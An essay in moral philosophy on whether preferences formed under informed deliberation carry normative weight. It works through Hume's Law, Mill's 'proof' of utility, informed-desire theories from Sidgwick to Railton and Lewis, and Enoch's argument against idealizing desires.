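# Informed Deliberation and the Step from Preference to Value

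## Preferences, values and the premise that connects them

Informed deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against an option while understanding what it involves. Philosophers of well-being, democratic theorists and some AI researchers have proposed that the views people reach this way should count for more than the views they give when simply asked. The proposal connects what people want, which is a matter of psychology, to what is good or right, which is a matter of ethics.

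What people want can be a poor guide to what would benefit them, as two examples in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) show. Sobel imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. Eating it would benefit him even though he does not want it. In his weightier example, a woman desperately wants a marriage that would not benefit her. She is unaware that she and her high school sweetheart are incompatible and that their marriage would be doomed and unsatisfying.

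### Wanting a thing and the thing's being good

A preference is a person's state of wanting or favouring one thing over another. Her raw preference is what she favours when asked, with whatever information and attention she happens to have. Her informed preference is what she favours once she understands the options accurately. A value judgment is a judgment that something is good or bad, or better than something else, or that somebody ought to do it. Such a judgment is about value, which is the goodness of the thing itself, whatever anyone thinks of it.

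In ordinary speech, people often do not separate preferences from values. A resident who says "I'd prefer the tram" may mean that she likes trams or that a tram would be better for the city. *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* defends the old idea that to desire something is to be in a state in which it seems good. If that idea is right, preferences and values do overlap, because most preferences contain a value judgment or something close to one. But a thing can seem good and be bad, like the doomed marriage, so preferring something does not show that it is good.

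Stroud (1988), in *The Study of Human Nature and the Subjectivity of Value*, drew a general distinction between what people value and what is valuable. Human beings value some things more highly than others. This is a fact about the world but not an evaluative fact, because it concerns what people regard as better and leaves open whether it is better. Stroud made the point while explaining subjectivism, the view that there are no evaluative facts, which he went on to question. The distinction does not depend on subjectivism. If anything, someone who believes in evaluative facts needs it more, since on her view people can get those facts wrong.

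David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, gave the best-known warning about moving from facts to values. He complained in his *Treatise* that writers on morals start with statements about what is and then pass, without comment, to statements about what ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that, on the dominant twentieth-century reading, this complaint states a rule of logic known as "Hume's Law", which says that no one can validly infer an evaluative conclusion from purely factual premises. Other interpreters think Hume's claim is weaker. Some take him to deny only that strict demonstration can establish moral conclusions, which leaves room for probable arguments. Others take him to mean that people first discover virtue and vice through feeling, and that once they have these concepts, they may reason from facts about how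 observers respond to a trait to a conclusion about whether it is a virtue.

That last reading matters because inferring what is good from how observers respond is very close to the inference that defenders of informed deliberation want to make. So the whole difficulty should not rest on Hume's Law, which philosophers dispute both as a reading of Hume and as a thesis. Francis Snare, a critic the encyclopedia cites, pointed out that on the dominant reading Hume has to assume, without argument, that no factual statement is itself evaluative. It is enough to claim that "she wants it" does not by itself entail "it is good for her", since the woman in Sobel's example wants a marriage that would be bad for her. Anyone who infers the second from the first needs a further premise.

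Hume also had a fruit example, which helps to show where the further premise is hard to find. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* describes a person who sees a piece of fruit in the distance and wrongly believes that it would taste good. Hume regarded this as an innocent mistake of fact, to be regretted but not blamed. Once the person corrects the belief, she stops wanting the fruit. Hume then considered the suggestion that people can also be mistaken about what is right, and answered that such a mistake presupposes a real right and wrong, independent of the person's judgment. Most people will grant that a good taste is what matters in choosing fruit, so a person who learns how the fruit tastes has learned nearly all she needs. But when people disagree about how long prison sentences should be, they disagree about what matters as well as about the facts. If a person changes her mind after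 reading the figures, that does not by itself show that her old view was wrong about justice.

### Mill's step from "desired" to "desirable"

In the most famous attempt to get from preference to value, a single paragraph of *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argued that happiness is desirable as an end, that is, worth wanting for its own sake. He conceded that claims about ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, and offered an analogy instead. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Similarly, he wrote, the sole evidence that anything is desirable is that people actually desire it. He reasoned that since each person desires his own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all persons taken together.

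Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, thought the error in this argument so obvious that he wondered how Mill had missed it. "Desirable" means what ought to be desired or deserves to be, just as "detestable" means what ought to be detested, whereas "visible" means only able to be seen. Moore added that bad desires are possible, and that Mill himself spoke elsewhere of better and nobler objects of desire, which makes no sense if a thing is good simply because people desire it. He also objected that if whatever people desire is thereby good, everyone already has a motive to pursue the good, and Mill had no reason to take such pains to find one.

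Moore was right that "desirable" means worthy of desire rather than able to be desired, but it is less clear that he was right about Mill. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, argues that Mill never equated being desired with being desirable, and instead treated desire as something like perception. A person who sees a red apple has evidence that it is red because it looks red to her, and a person who desires something has evidence that it is good because it appears good to her. The evidence is what the experience presents, not the fact that she had it. On this reading, Mill respected the rule that evaluative conclusions require evaluative premises, because the desire itself supplies the evaluative element. Sayre-McCord does not endorse the whole proof, chiefly because he does not accept the psychological claims it depends on, including Mill's claim that people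 desire things only in proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of them.

Some interpreters read the paragraph differently, taking Mill to argue that people can be obliged to desire only what they are able to desire, and that happiness is the one thing they are able to desire as an end. Sayre-McCord objects that this would leave happiness as the only remaining candidate, with no positive argument that it is good. Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, finds the argument tight but deeply incoherent, and traces the incoherence to Mill's instrumentalism, the doctrine that practical reasoning only finds means to ends a person already has.

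Mill's argument from what people want to what they should do has two gaps, one between what is wanted and what is good, and one between what is good and what should be done. *Mill's Utilitarianism* (1985), an essay credited to Priestley, reconstructs the second step. Mill wanted to conclude that people should do whatever would cause more happiness than any alternative. If happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake, then the action that causes the most happiness has the most desirable consequences, but it doesn't follow that anyone should perform it. For that, Mill needed the further premise, which he never stated, that people should perform an action exactly when its results are more desirable than those of every other option open to them. The essay offers a possible defence, which is that "it should be done" and "it would have the most desirable consequences" may come to the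 same thing on analysis. Many people would reject that equation, for instance anyone who thinks it wrong to break a promise for a slightly better result.

Henry Sidgwick, who later worked out much of Mill's ethics in detail, tried to repair the notion of the desirable. In a passage Sobel quotes, he proposed that the desirable is what a person would desire if she had a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what having it would be like. This is not necessarily what ought to be desired. Theories of informed desire start from this proposal. It handles the pineapple and the marriage well, since a perfect forecast would change both desires. But what a person would want under a perfect forecast is still a fact about her wants, though a harder one to discover, so Sidgwick improved the starting point without taking the step to value. Stroud makes the same observation about theories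 on which calling an act vicious means that it would produce certain feelings in people of a certain kind. Whether it would do so is a straightforward matter of fact.

### The bridge premise

The case for informed deliberation has the same structure, and it fits in three lines:

1. Under conditions C, people judge that X.
2. What people judge under conditions C has normative weight.
3. So X has normative weight.

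X stands for a view, such as "the city should build a tram line". C stands for the idealizing conditions (accurate information, balanced arguments, an equal chance to speak and enough time), which are meant to make a view count for more. A considered judgment is a view that someone holds after weighing information and competing arguments. The normative weight of a view is how much reason it gives people to act on it or to believe it is right.

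The argument is valid, and it does not violate Hume's Law, because line 2 already contains a normative term. The only difficulty is whether line 2 is true.

Line 1 is a factual claim that researchers can study. They can run a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and take part in a moderated discussion. They can also use an AI mediator, a language-model system that turns individual opinions into a statement the group may endorse. With larger samples and repeated trials, they can become quite sure what people judge under given conditions.

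Line 2 is the bridge premise, the value-laden step from a fact about what people favour to a claim about what ought to be done. More data about what people favour cannot establish it. Suppose a sceptic accepts that 70 per cent of a well-briefed sample favour the tram and asks why that should matter to anyone outside the sample. Repeating the exercise in ten more cities would only show her what people favour there. Asking the participants does not help either. If nine in ten of them judge, after careful discussion, that considered judgments deserve extra weight, the researchers have found another instance of line 1, with "considered judgments deserve extra weight" in place of X. The sceptic can accept that finding too and still ask why it should matter to anyone outside the sample.

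Facts can still be relevant to the bridge premise once someone has accepted a value to start from. If a reader accepts that views resting on false beliefs deserve less weight, then evidence that discussion removes false beliefs gives her a reason to favour views formed after discussion.

The usual claim is also comparative, namely that a judgment formed under C has more weight than the view the same person held before. Few people think a raw preference counts for nothing. A patient who refuses an operation she has not bothered to read about still has a say over her own body. An argument that considered judgments have some weight is therefore not enough to support the comparative claim.

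### Three kinds of weight

The bridge premise can be true in three quite different ways, and the arguments for each have little in common.

A view has constitutive weight if holding it under the right conditions makes its object valuable. For example, if a person has tasted two flavours of ice cream carefully, with a clean palate and an ordinary appetite, and likes butter pecan better, then butter pecan is her favourite, and there is no further fact about her favourite flavour that she could be wrong about. Sobel describes this relation by saying that desires of the right sort ground what is good for a person rather than merely track it.

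A view carries evidential weight if it is a sign of something that is valuable independently of that view. Suppose walkers who have studied the map and the weather favour the northern path because they think it is safer. Their view does not make the path safe, and they would be wrong if there were a rockfall they did not know about, but a newcomer has good reason to follow them. Sayre-McCord reads Mill's argument as treating desire as evidence in this sense.

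A decision has procedural weight when it comes from a fair process, whether or not it is correct. If neighbours who share a garden hear everyone out and then vote to plant vegetables instead of a lawn, someone who still thinks the lawn was better has a reason to go along with the vegetables, even if she doesn't believe the majority knew best.

A single exercise can produce all three kinds of weight at once, which makes it easy to mistake support for one as support for another. The fairness of a discussion gives participants a reason to accept the outcome, but it may be no evidence that the outcome is true. Expert briefings may make a group's view more reliable without giving people who were absent any reason to feel bound by it.

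### What a partial bridge would be

Line 2 is a partial bridge from preference to value. Deliberation gives a view some weight, which other reasons can defeat. On a full bridge, whatever people judge under C would be right. Moore's remark about bad desires counts against a premise that strong, since a person might understand exactly what cruelty is like for its victim and still want it.

Probability can make the idea of evidential weight exact. The odds that X is right, after learning that people under C judge that X, equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability that they would judge that X if X were right, divided by the probability that they would judge that X if it were wrong. If these probabilities are 80 and 40 per cent, the ratio is two. Someone who thought X as likely right as wrong should now put its chance at two in three, while someone who had strong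 grounds against X and gave it one chance in ten should rise only to about 18 per cent. Both should become more confident in X, but neither can treat the question as settled. The bridge premise is now contained in the two probabilities, because to estimate them someone must already have a way of telling right views from wrong ones other than asking the group.

Other reasons can defeat a deliberated view by outweighing it or by undermining it. A panel of residents might study the evidence and favour closing their street to cars. If the fire service then reports that its engines could no longer reach the houses, safety may outweigh the panel's view, but that view is still a reason to look for a gate that firefighters can open. If instead the briefing papers understated the traffic on neighbouring streets by a factor of ten, the panel did not have accurate information, so conditions C did not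 hold and its view loses its special weight. Sayre-McCord's comparison with sight fits the outweighing case. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and how it looks remains evidence, though better evidence outweighs it.

Constitutive weight can also be partial, though its limits are different. Sobel confines his argument to well-being, meaning what is good for the person who has the desire. He notes that theories of this kind have traditionally allowed some informed desires to have no connection with a person's own good, which leaves room for someone to knowingly sacrifice herself for others. Even if an informed preference makes something good for one person, other people's interests still bear on whether she, or a government acting for her, ought to bring it about. In the procedural case, the neighbours' fair vote gives each of them a reason to comply,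 but not one strong enough to justify planting over the only wheelchair path. Anyone who finds that the plan would do so has grounds to stop the digging, and the vote gives her a reason to return to the group before redrawing the plan herself.

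## What information corrects in a preference

Philosophers have discussed accurate information more than any other condition that might belong in C. Sobel names nine, from Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century to Shelly Kagan in the twentieth, who developed or endorsed the idea that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew more. They agree that ignorance can spoil a preference but disagree about what else can. Whether any of their accounts supports the bridge premise depends on how a fact changes someone's mind. A resident who favoured the tram only because she thought it would reach the hospital may learn that it will not. Another resident may have known the route all along but leave the briefing caring less about the hospital than about the trees along the line.

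### Six accounts of informed preference

The modern accounts go back to a chapter of *Utilitarianism* before the "proof". Mill needed a way to rank pleasures by quality as well as amount, and proposed asking people who know both. If all or almost all of those who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to, that one is more desirable. Where these competent judges differ, the majority decides. Mill allowed no appeal from their verdict, because even when comparing two pains, only people who have felt both can judge which is worse.

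Mill idealizes a judge's acquaintance with the two pleasures but not her character. She must have experienced both and still be able to enjoy both. He admits that people often choose the nearer good while knowing it is the lesser, but he doesn't count this as evidence about which good is greater. He also doubts that anyone who could still enjoy both kinds of pleasure ever calmly chose the lower. He believes that people who give up poetry for drink have already lost the capacity for poetry, so they no longer qualify as judges. This makes his verdict rather too hard to challenge, because anyone who permanently abandons the higher pleasure is disqualified from judging it.

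Sidgwick's "perfect forecast", in *Methods of Ethics*, applies the test within a single person. He explains why the forecast has to be emotional as well as intellectual with the example of a man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The man foresees the bad effects but does not "fore-feel" them, so they barely alter what he wants now. Something can also be desirable in itself but bad on the whole because of what comes with it. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination.

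Sidgwick included the word "now" because some conduct changes what people want. A man may live to his death as a contented pig, regretting nothing, when he might have been something better. Sidgwick did not want that man's later satisfaction to determine what was good for him, so he used the desires the man has before he chooses. This version idealizes the man's foresight and imagination but still defines his good by his present desires. Sidgwick observed that it contains no judgment of value. He then said that it was closer to common sense to define a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, which puts a normative term back into the definition.

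Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, used a thinner notion of reason. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he held that what is good for a person is the satisfaction of her rational desires, and that a desire is rational if it would survive exposure, "in an ideally vivid way", to all the relevant information available to her. Brandt called this exposure cognitive psychotherapy. The person represents the facts to herself repeatedly and vividly, at suitable moments, and nobody tells her what to want. A man who was bitten by a dog when he was four might lose his hatred of all dogs after enough vivid reminders that most of them are harmless. Brandt's test idealizes the supply of facts, the logic and the vividness, but it sets no limits on what a person may desire, so any desire that survives is rational, however odd or cruel.

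In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest from true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotions. Her true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi held that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone must be her own wants, but he thought her true preferences could still include sadism, envy and resentment. He excluded these from his measure of social welfare in a separate step, arguing that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

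The philosopher Peter Railton developed a more elaborate theory to avoid the conditional fallacy, in which an imagined change to a person alters what the theory was meant to assess. For example, a person who knew everything would have no use for a map, but a map could still be useful to somebody who is lost. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes how Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and no defect in choosing means to ends. The theory then asks what A+ would want A to want, given A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself. Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. His informed self knows that clear liquids would help, and would want him to want those instead.

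In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the American philosopher David Lewis (2009) gave the most concise definition of a value, as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he did not crave it desires smoking without valuing it. Lewis idealizes the person's imagination and does not require brilliance or faultless reasoning. He also has to settle who "we" are, since two people could imagine a life equally well and value it differently. Michael Smith, who contributed to the original symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), points out that Lewis was analysing value in general, whereas Smith's own subject was moral rightness.

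### Mistakes about means and changes of end

An end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is something she wants for what it leads to. In a passage quoted in the MIT notes, Hume held that a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false supposition or if the person acting on it chooses means insufficient for its end. Otherwise, he held, a man is not unreasonable even if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

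The standard formula for the value of an option keeps the two apart:

value of an option = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × worth of the outcome)

Probabilities represent the facts about what an option will lead to, and worths represent a person's ends. We can test a change of mind by keeping her old worths, putting in the corrected probabilities, and seeing whether her new preference follows. If it does, the information corrected a mistake about means; otherwise, her ends have changed as well.

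To apply the test, suppose a town has 100 workers who each earn 10 an hour, or 1,000 in total. A proposal would raise the wage to 15 but eliminate some jobs, and workers who lost their jobs would earn nothing. One voter cares only about the workers' total pay. She has heard that 5 jobs would go, which would leave 95 workers earning a total of 1,425 an hour, so she favours the proposal. Then she reads in a reliable study that 40 jobs would go. The remaining 60 workers would earn only 900, so she turns against it. Her end, total pay, has not changed. Given that end, anyone could calculate that she should favour the proposal if it eliminates up to 33 jobs and oppose it if it eliminates 34 or more.

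A second voter knows from the start that 20 workers will lose their jobs. The 80 who keep theirs gain 5 each, or 400 in total, and the other 20 lose 10 each, or 200 in total. At first she counts gains and losses equally and favours the proposal. Later she comes to think that a loss matters three times as much as a gain of the same size. The losses now count as 600 against gains of 400, so she opposes it. Any weight above two would have changed her view. She has learned nothing new about jobs or pay, and she could not work out the right weight from employment figures.

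A survey that recorded only each voter's answer before and after would show the same switch in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we also need to know what each voter believed and cared about. Even then, the result can depend on how we describe a voter's end. Suppose the second voter always cared about how well the workers' lives go, and used pay as a rough measure of it. If she then learns that losing a job does far more harm than the lost wages suggest, her new weighting corrects a mistake about means. But this redescription is legitimate only if she had the broader end beforehand. If she could redescribe her end after every change of mind, no change would ever count as a change of end.

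In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) accepts the instrumental picture of reason and uses Hume's "sensible knave", a man who cheats whenever it suits him, to show what such reasoning leaves unchanged. Railton's knave understands what justice is, agrees that his attitude is unjust, and knows that most people's lives go better for being just. He can still ask why that should matter to him. He makes no factual mistake, so there is nothing for information to correct.

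### Eight ways to change one's mind

Defenders of informed preferences appeal to cases of several kinds, and the same test sorts them. The people in this table are invented.

| Kind of case | Example | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Ana gives money to a hospital charity, then learns that it is a fraud. | Her belief about means |
| Self-knowledge | Ben wants to be a doctor, then realises that the wish grew out of a need to please his father. | Usually an end |
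| Argument | Carla thinks a policy is right whenever it helps most people, until a friend shows her that this would permit a majority to enslave a few. | An end |
| Vividness | Dev knows the figures on famine, visits a relief camp and gives away half his savings. | Open to dispute |
| Weak will | Ewa agrees that her tooth must come out, and keeps cancelling the appointment. | Her conduct, not her ends |
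| Circular preferences | Femi prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A. | An end |
| Inconsistency | Greta thinks it wrong to eat dogs and fine to eat pigs, and sees no relevant difference between them. | A judgment about what matters |
| Vicious desire | Hugo wants a colleague to fail and wishes that he didn't. | An end |

Only Ana's case is plainly a correction about means. She wanted to help patients, and her money was not doing that. Ben's could be one too, if he wanted a medical career as a way to his father's approval and now learns that his father does not care. But if he has learned only where the wish came from, he knows nothing new about medicine. To drop the wish for that reason, he must also believe that desires with such a history are not worth keeping.

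Dev's case is harder to classify. Sidgwick would probably say that Dev foresaw the hunger without fore-feeling it, and that the visit taught him what hunger is like. That seems right but incomplete, because a visit makes only one side of the choice vivid. If the savings were for his daughter's treatment, her pain deserves the same imaginative effort. Sidgwick's full definition requires a person to realise in imagination the consequences of every course open to him, so a charity's film about a single village does not meet it.

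Ewa isn't missing any facts, and by her own standards going to the dentist is the better choice. Harsanyi handles her case by requiring a state of mind suited to rational choice, a condition that concerns her mood rather than her information.

Femi can learn something useful about means, namely that if he will pay 10 each time to swap a flat for one he prefers, three swaps will return him to his original flat, 30 poorer. That gives him a reason to break the circle, but he can break it in three places. Reversing his preference between A and B puts flat B on top, reversing B and C puts C on top, and reversing C and A puts A on top. The money he stands to lose doesn't help him choose among them. Greta is in the same position with her three convictions. She cannot consistently keep them all, and she has to decide for herself whether to stop eating pigs, stop objecting to people who eat dogs,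 or look again for a difference between pigs and dogs.

Hugo's malice toward his colleague involves no mistake about the colleague. Lewis can still favor Hugo's wish to be rid of it, because on his theory, to value something is to desire to desire it. But if another man felt the same malice and remained glad of it however fully he imagined it, the theory would give no grounds for correcting him.

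The bridge premise is easier to defend when information corrects a belief about means, because the person's own ends supply the value. A sceptic who grants that Ana's wish to help patients counts for something has to grant that her informed choice of charity counts for more than her mistaken one. When the ends themselves change, the sceptic can accept every fact and still ask why the later ends should prevail. Sen and Williams give a further reason for caution in their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, where they observe that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. An accurate briefing about the regime might well make her desire it less.

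### Facts that move a person without giving a reason

Loeb (1995) attributes the lasting appeal of full-information theories to the intuitions that what is good for a person should be able to motivate her and that she is better placed to see her good when she knows more. Loeb argues that no single theory can fully accommodate both intuitions, and ultimately rejects full-information theories. The intuitions diverge when a fact changes a desire merely causally, as a blow to the head might, without giving the person any reason to want something else.

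Brandt's account is the most vulnerable to this objection. Suppose a man enjoys a glass of beer in the evening. Every night for a month he vividly pictures yeast turning sugar into alcohol. Everything he pictures is true and he already believed it, but by the end of the month he is sick of beer. Because exposure to the facts removed his desire, Brandt's definition makes the desire irrational, though none of the facts counts against drinking beer. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues more generally that cognitive psychotherapy is conditioning, which Brandt conflates with reasoning, and that at best it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

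Brandt's answer, as quoted in the same book, was that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure actually would diminish it, rather than conceivably could. The book rejects this distinction because what "would" happen is still hypothetical. That is not a good enough reason, since a hypothetical question can have a definite answer, such as whether a glass would break if someone dropped it. But Brandt's answer does not resolve the case of the beer drinker, whose desire really did fade.

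Sobel gives a better reply in answering David Enoch's doubt that theories of this kind have any good reason to idealize desires. In Sobel's view, the purpose of giving a person information and experience is to help her understand accurately what an option would be like. A defender of informed preferences can therefore exclude the month of yeast, because it left the man with no better understanding of what drinking beer is like. The clean palate in the ice-cream test serves the same purpose, since a lingering taste of toothpaste would change which flavour the taster prefers without helping her understand the flavours.

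I think the reply is incomplete, and it conflicts with Brandt's aim of finding a test that a psychologist could apply without any view about what is worth wanting. Sobel's rationale requires someone to judge which effects of a fact come from understanding the option and which are side effects, and that judgement can be contentious. A diner who learns how a farm kept its calves may lose her taste for veal. She now has a truer picture of what she would be paying for, but she may also feel a disgust that would fade by morning. The reply also doesn't show that an accurate picture must give her a reason to change her ends. It makes that plausible for flavours, where the only thing to get right is what she likes, but much less plausible for prison sentences or wages, which affect other people.

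### Advice from a better-informed self

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, turns from means to ends. Lonnie's case looks easy because everyone assumes that he wants to be well, and clear liquids are a means to that. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and feels like turning on the radio, although there is only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music would be good for David in itself, and that his idealized self would therefore want him to go. The question is how anyone else could know this.

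Zhuang considers three possibilities and finds each unsatisfactory. The first is that only the idealized David can tell what is good for him. The theory then rests on a personal desire it has not explained, and David's good is just what David thinks is good for him, which Zhuang regards as circular. The second is that observers can tell because David is already a fan of music. His good then depends on his present state of mind, although Railton promised facts independent of anyone's opinion, and the explanation fails for people who have never heard music but would love it. The third is that observers can work out that David would become a fan if he were fully informed. But the actual David may feel nothing for music, and it is hard to see why the tastes of someone he has not become should give him a reason to go out.

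Railton's defenders can answer much of this. It is a fact about David that music would delight him, even if nobody knows it, just as an undiagnosed allergy would be. Zhuang anticipates this point and replies that the theory still rests on an unexplained desire. But what David would want if he knew more differs from what he now thinks is good for him, so the definition is not circular, though it may leave the psychology unfinished. His good can also depend on his mind without depending on his opinions, because people are often wrong about what they would enjoy. Zhuang concludes by leaving room for such a defence, allowing that natural facts about a person might supply the normative force even when nobody can know what the idealized self would choose.

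The unmoved David is the hardest of the three for Railton, but the design with two selves helps because A+ advises A as A actually is. An adviser who knew David would be bored and cold in the crowd, and who wanted the best for him, would not advise him to go to the festival. But if David would be enjoying himself within ten minutes, he has as good a reason to go as Sobel has to try pineapple.

The remaining question is whether an idealized self's desires have authority over the actual person. On Zhuang's reading, Railton treats it as a psychological fact that people count it against a desire when their idealized self would not support it. Many people probably do, but someone who does not is hardly making a factual mistake. Murphy (1999) discusses the related complaint that the idealized self's desires would lack authority, which he connects with Connie Rosati (*Full Information Accounts of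 the Good*, 1995). He compares it with a familiar objection to John Rawls's theory of justice, that a bargain between imaginary people does not bind real ones. Lonnie can accept the advice about clear liquids because he already wants to be well. If the same adviser told him to leave his family and take up the cello, he could believe that he would want this with full information and still wonder whether he should listen to the person he would have become.

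## Whether an informed preference creates value or detects it

Suppose Lonnie asks why it should matter to him what he would want with full information. One friend might give his informed preference evidential weight, saying that his informed self can better see what is good for him, much as a doctor can better see what is wrong with him. Another might give it constitutive weight, saying that a thing is good for him because he would want it if he knew enough. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that anyone who takes the second view will struggle to explain why the information matters.

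### Enoch's argument

Enoch's targets are response-dependence theories, on which things have value because of how people respond to them. Marko Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, gives their general form:

an object has property F if and only if it is disposed to produce response R in person P under conditions C

On this kind of account, an object has a property because of the response it would produce under certain conditions. If the property is being good for a person, the response is her desire, and the conditions are full information, the account is a theory of informed preference. In this debate, a subjectivist holds that a person's desires make things good for her. (Stroud used the word in a different sense.) A realist holds that facts about value do not depend on anyone's responses.

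The argument has five steps:

1. On an idealizing theory, responses under conditions C make things valuable, and other responses do not count.
2. A theorist who lets only some responses count owes a reason for choosing those.
3. The natural reason for improving a way of finding something out is that it becomes more reliable about a fact that does not depend on it.
4. If responses under C make things valuable, there is no independent fact about value for them to be reliable about.
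5. So the theorist must either accept that value is independent of our responses or find another reason for idealizing.

Enoch supports the third step with the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no such reason. In that case, Enoch wrote, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". Similarly, if the woman's wanting to marry her high school sweetheart made the marriage good for her, not knowing that they were incompatible could not make her wrong about it, just as a flat battery could not make the watch wrong if its reading determined the time.

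Sobel's subjectivist can answer that things are good for the woman because she would want them if she had full information, and that she would not then want the marriage. Enoch accepts that the theory implies this, but asks why anyone would build it that way unless they already thought the marriage was bad for her and needed a theory with that result.

The second step also needs support, since a theorist might say that she started with informed desires and never had to exclude any others. Enoch replies that people adopt response-dependence theories because of concerns about actual people. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her, and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what she does. Both concerns favor actual desires, because only those move actual people. Enoch infers that nobody would have idealized if actual desires had given believable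 answers, so the appeal to full information looks like an ad hoc fix for a theory that had failed.

### The reasons Enoch considers for idealizing

Enoch considers the reasons a theorist might offer for appealing to informed preferences. He doesn't object to the natural reason, that better conditions make people more reliable judges of value, but he thinks only a realist can give it.

A theorist might defend idealized theories by saying that they get the right answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but says it is not enough. Many theories could in principle match the same verdicts, so a theory needs some other attraction. Sobel replies that getting the right answers cannot be what tempted so many philosophers to idealize. Critics often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging a theory to produce particular answers would hardly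 choose one whose answers are so hard to discover. But a theorist who is confident about pineapple and doomed marriages can choose full information because it handles both, without knowing what it implies about most other choices.

Lewis suggested a justification from ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the result more than their first reaction. Enoch agrees that people do this, but he thinks they do it because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that imagination helps them discover values that are already there.

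Enoch illustrates the point with an invented theory of religious duty. Its supporters do not believe in God, but they hold that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense it as required. When asked why the conditions must be ideal, they reply that believers trust prophets more in those conditions. But believers do so because they think such prophets are better at discovering what God requires, and someone who denies that there is anything to discover cannot give that reason. Enoch thinks the same is true of theorists who appeal to the way people justify value judgments.

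Jurjako objects that God is essential to the religious practice, whereas nobody has shown that independent values are essential to ordinary talk about reasons. He cites a 2013 survey by Jennifer Wright, Piper Grandjean and Cullen McWhite, in which around 60 per cent of participants classed stem cell research, assisted suicide and first-trimester abortion as moral issues, but most of them thought disagreement about these issues was a matter of personal opinion. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, doubts that such surveys show this much, because a participant who says both sides of a moral dispute can be correct may mean only that an act can be permissible in one situation and wrong in another, which a realist can accept. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, answers that neutral results would still help him, because Enoch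 needs ordinary talk to be committed to realism.

Enoch had already said that the commitments built into a practice matter more than what participants say about it. If he is right, the surveys cannot refute him, but they do give him more reason to explain how he knows what those commitments are. Until he does, Lewis's justification is in doubt, though not refuted.

Finally, a theorist can offer a revisionary account. She agrees that ordinary practice presupposes independent values, argues that there are none, and proposes a replacement that keeps as much of the practice as possible. The replacement favors informed preferences because people already give more credence to views formed with good information. Enoch concedes that his argument does not undermine this rationale. He concludes that only a revisionary theory is likely to be able to idealize without being objectionably ad hoc. Sobel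 observes that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession exempts many of the people Enoch seemed to be criticizing.

The revisionary theorist still has to show that the ordinary view is mistaken and that the replacement is worth having. Sun questions the second claim, suggesting that people need the concept of a moral reason because they want to say that some things matter regardless of what anyone wants. If nothing matters in that way, they might do better to drop the concept than to redefine it. Jurjako replies that rules about how people treat one another would still be useful, and that most people would probably still see a point in moral reasoning. He admits that this is a hunch and that he knows of no studies that test it. Sun's worry is less pressing for theories of a person's own good. Someone who stopped believing that pineapple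 could be good for her apart from her liking it would still want to know whether she would like it.

### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel also offers a rationale that he thinks Enoch overlooked. A person who desires an option under a false impression desires it as she imagines it and, in a sense, not as it is. If her desires make things good for her, then the desire that makes the marriage good or bad for her should be about the actual marriage, to the actual man. Accurate information ensures that it is. Sobel thinks this fits the way people talk, as when someone who gets what she wanted and is disappointed says that she never really wanted it.

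His ice-cream test shows how this can work without an independent standard of what is good. The testers can vary the order of the flavours and run the test double-blind, so that even its designer cannot steer the result towards a favourite. Like the clean palate, these precautions help the taster learn what each flavour tastes like to her, which does not depend on her preferences. They do not make her better at detecting which flavour is best for her to like, because there is no such fact. In Enoch's watch example, the only thing to get right is the time. The taster has to get the taste of butter pecan right before she responds to it, but her response is not a further reading that could be wrong. A subjectivist can therefore idealize what a person knows about an option while still letting her response settle its value for her.

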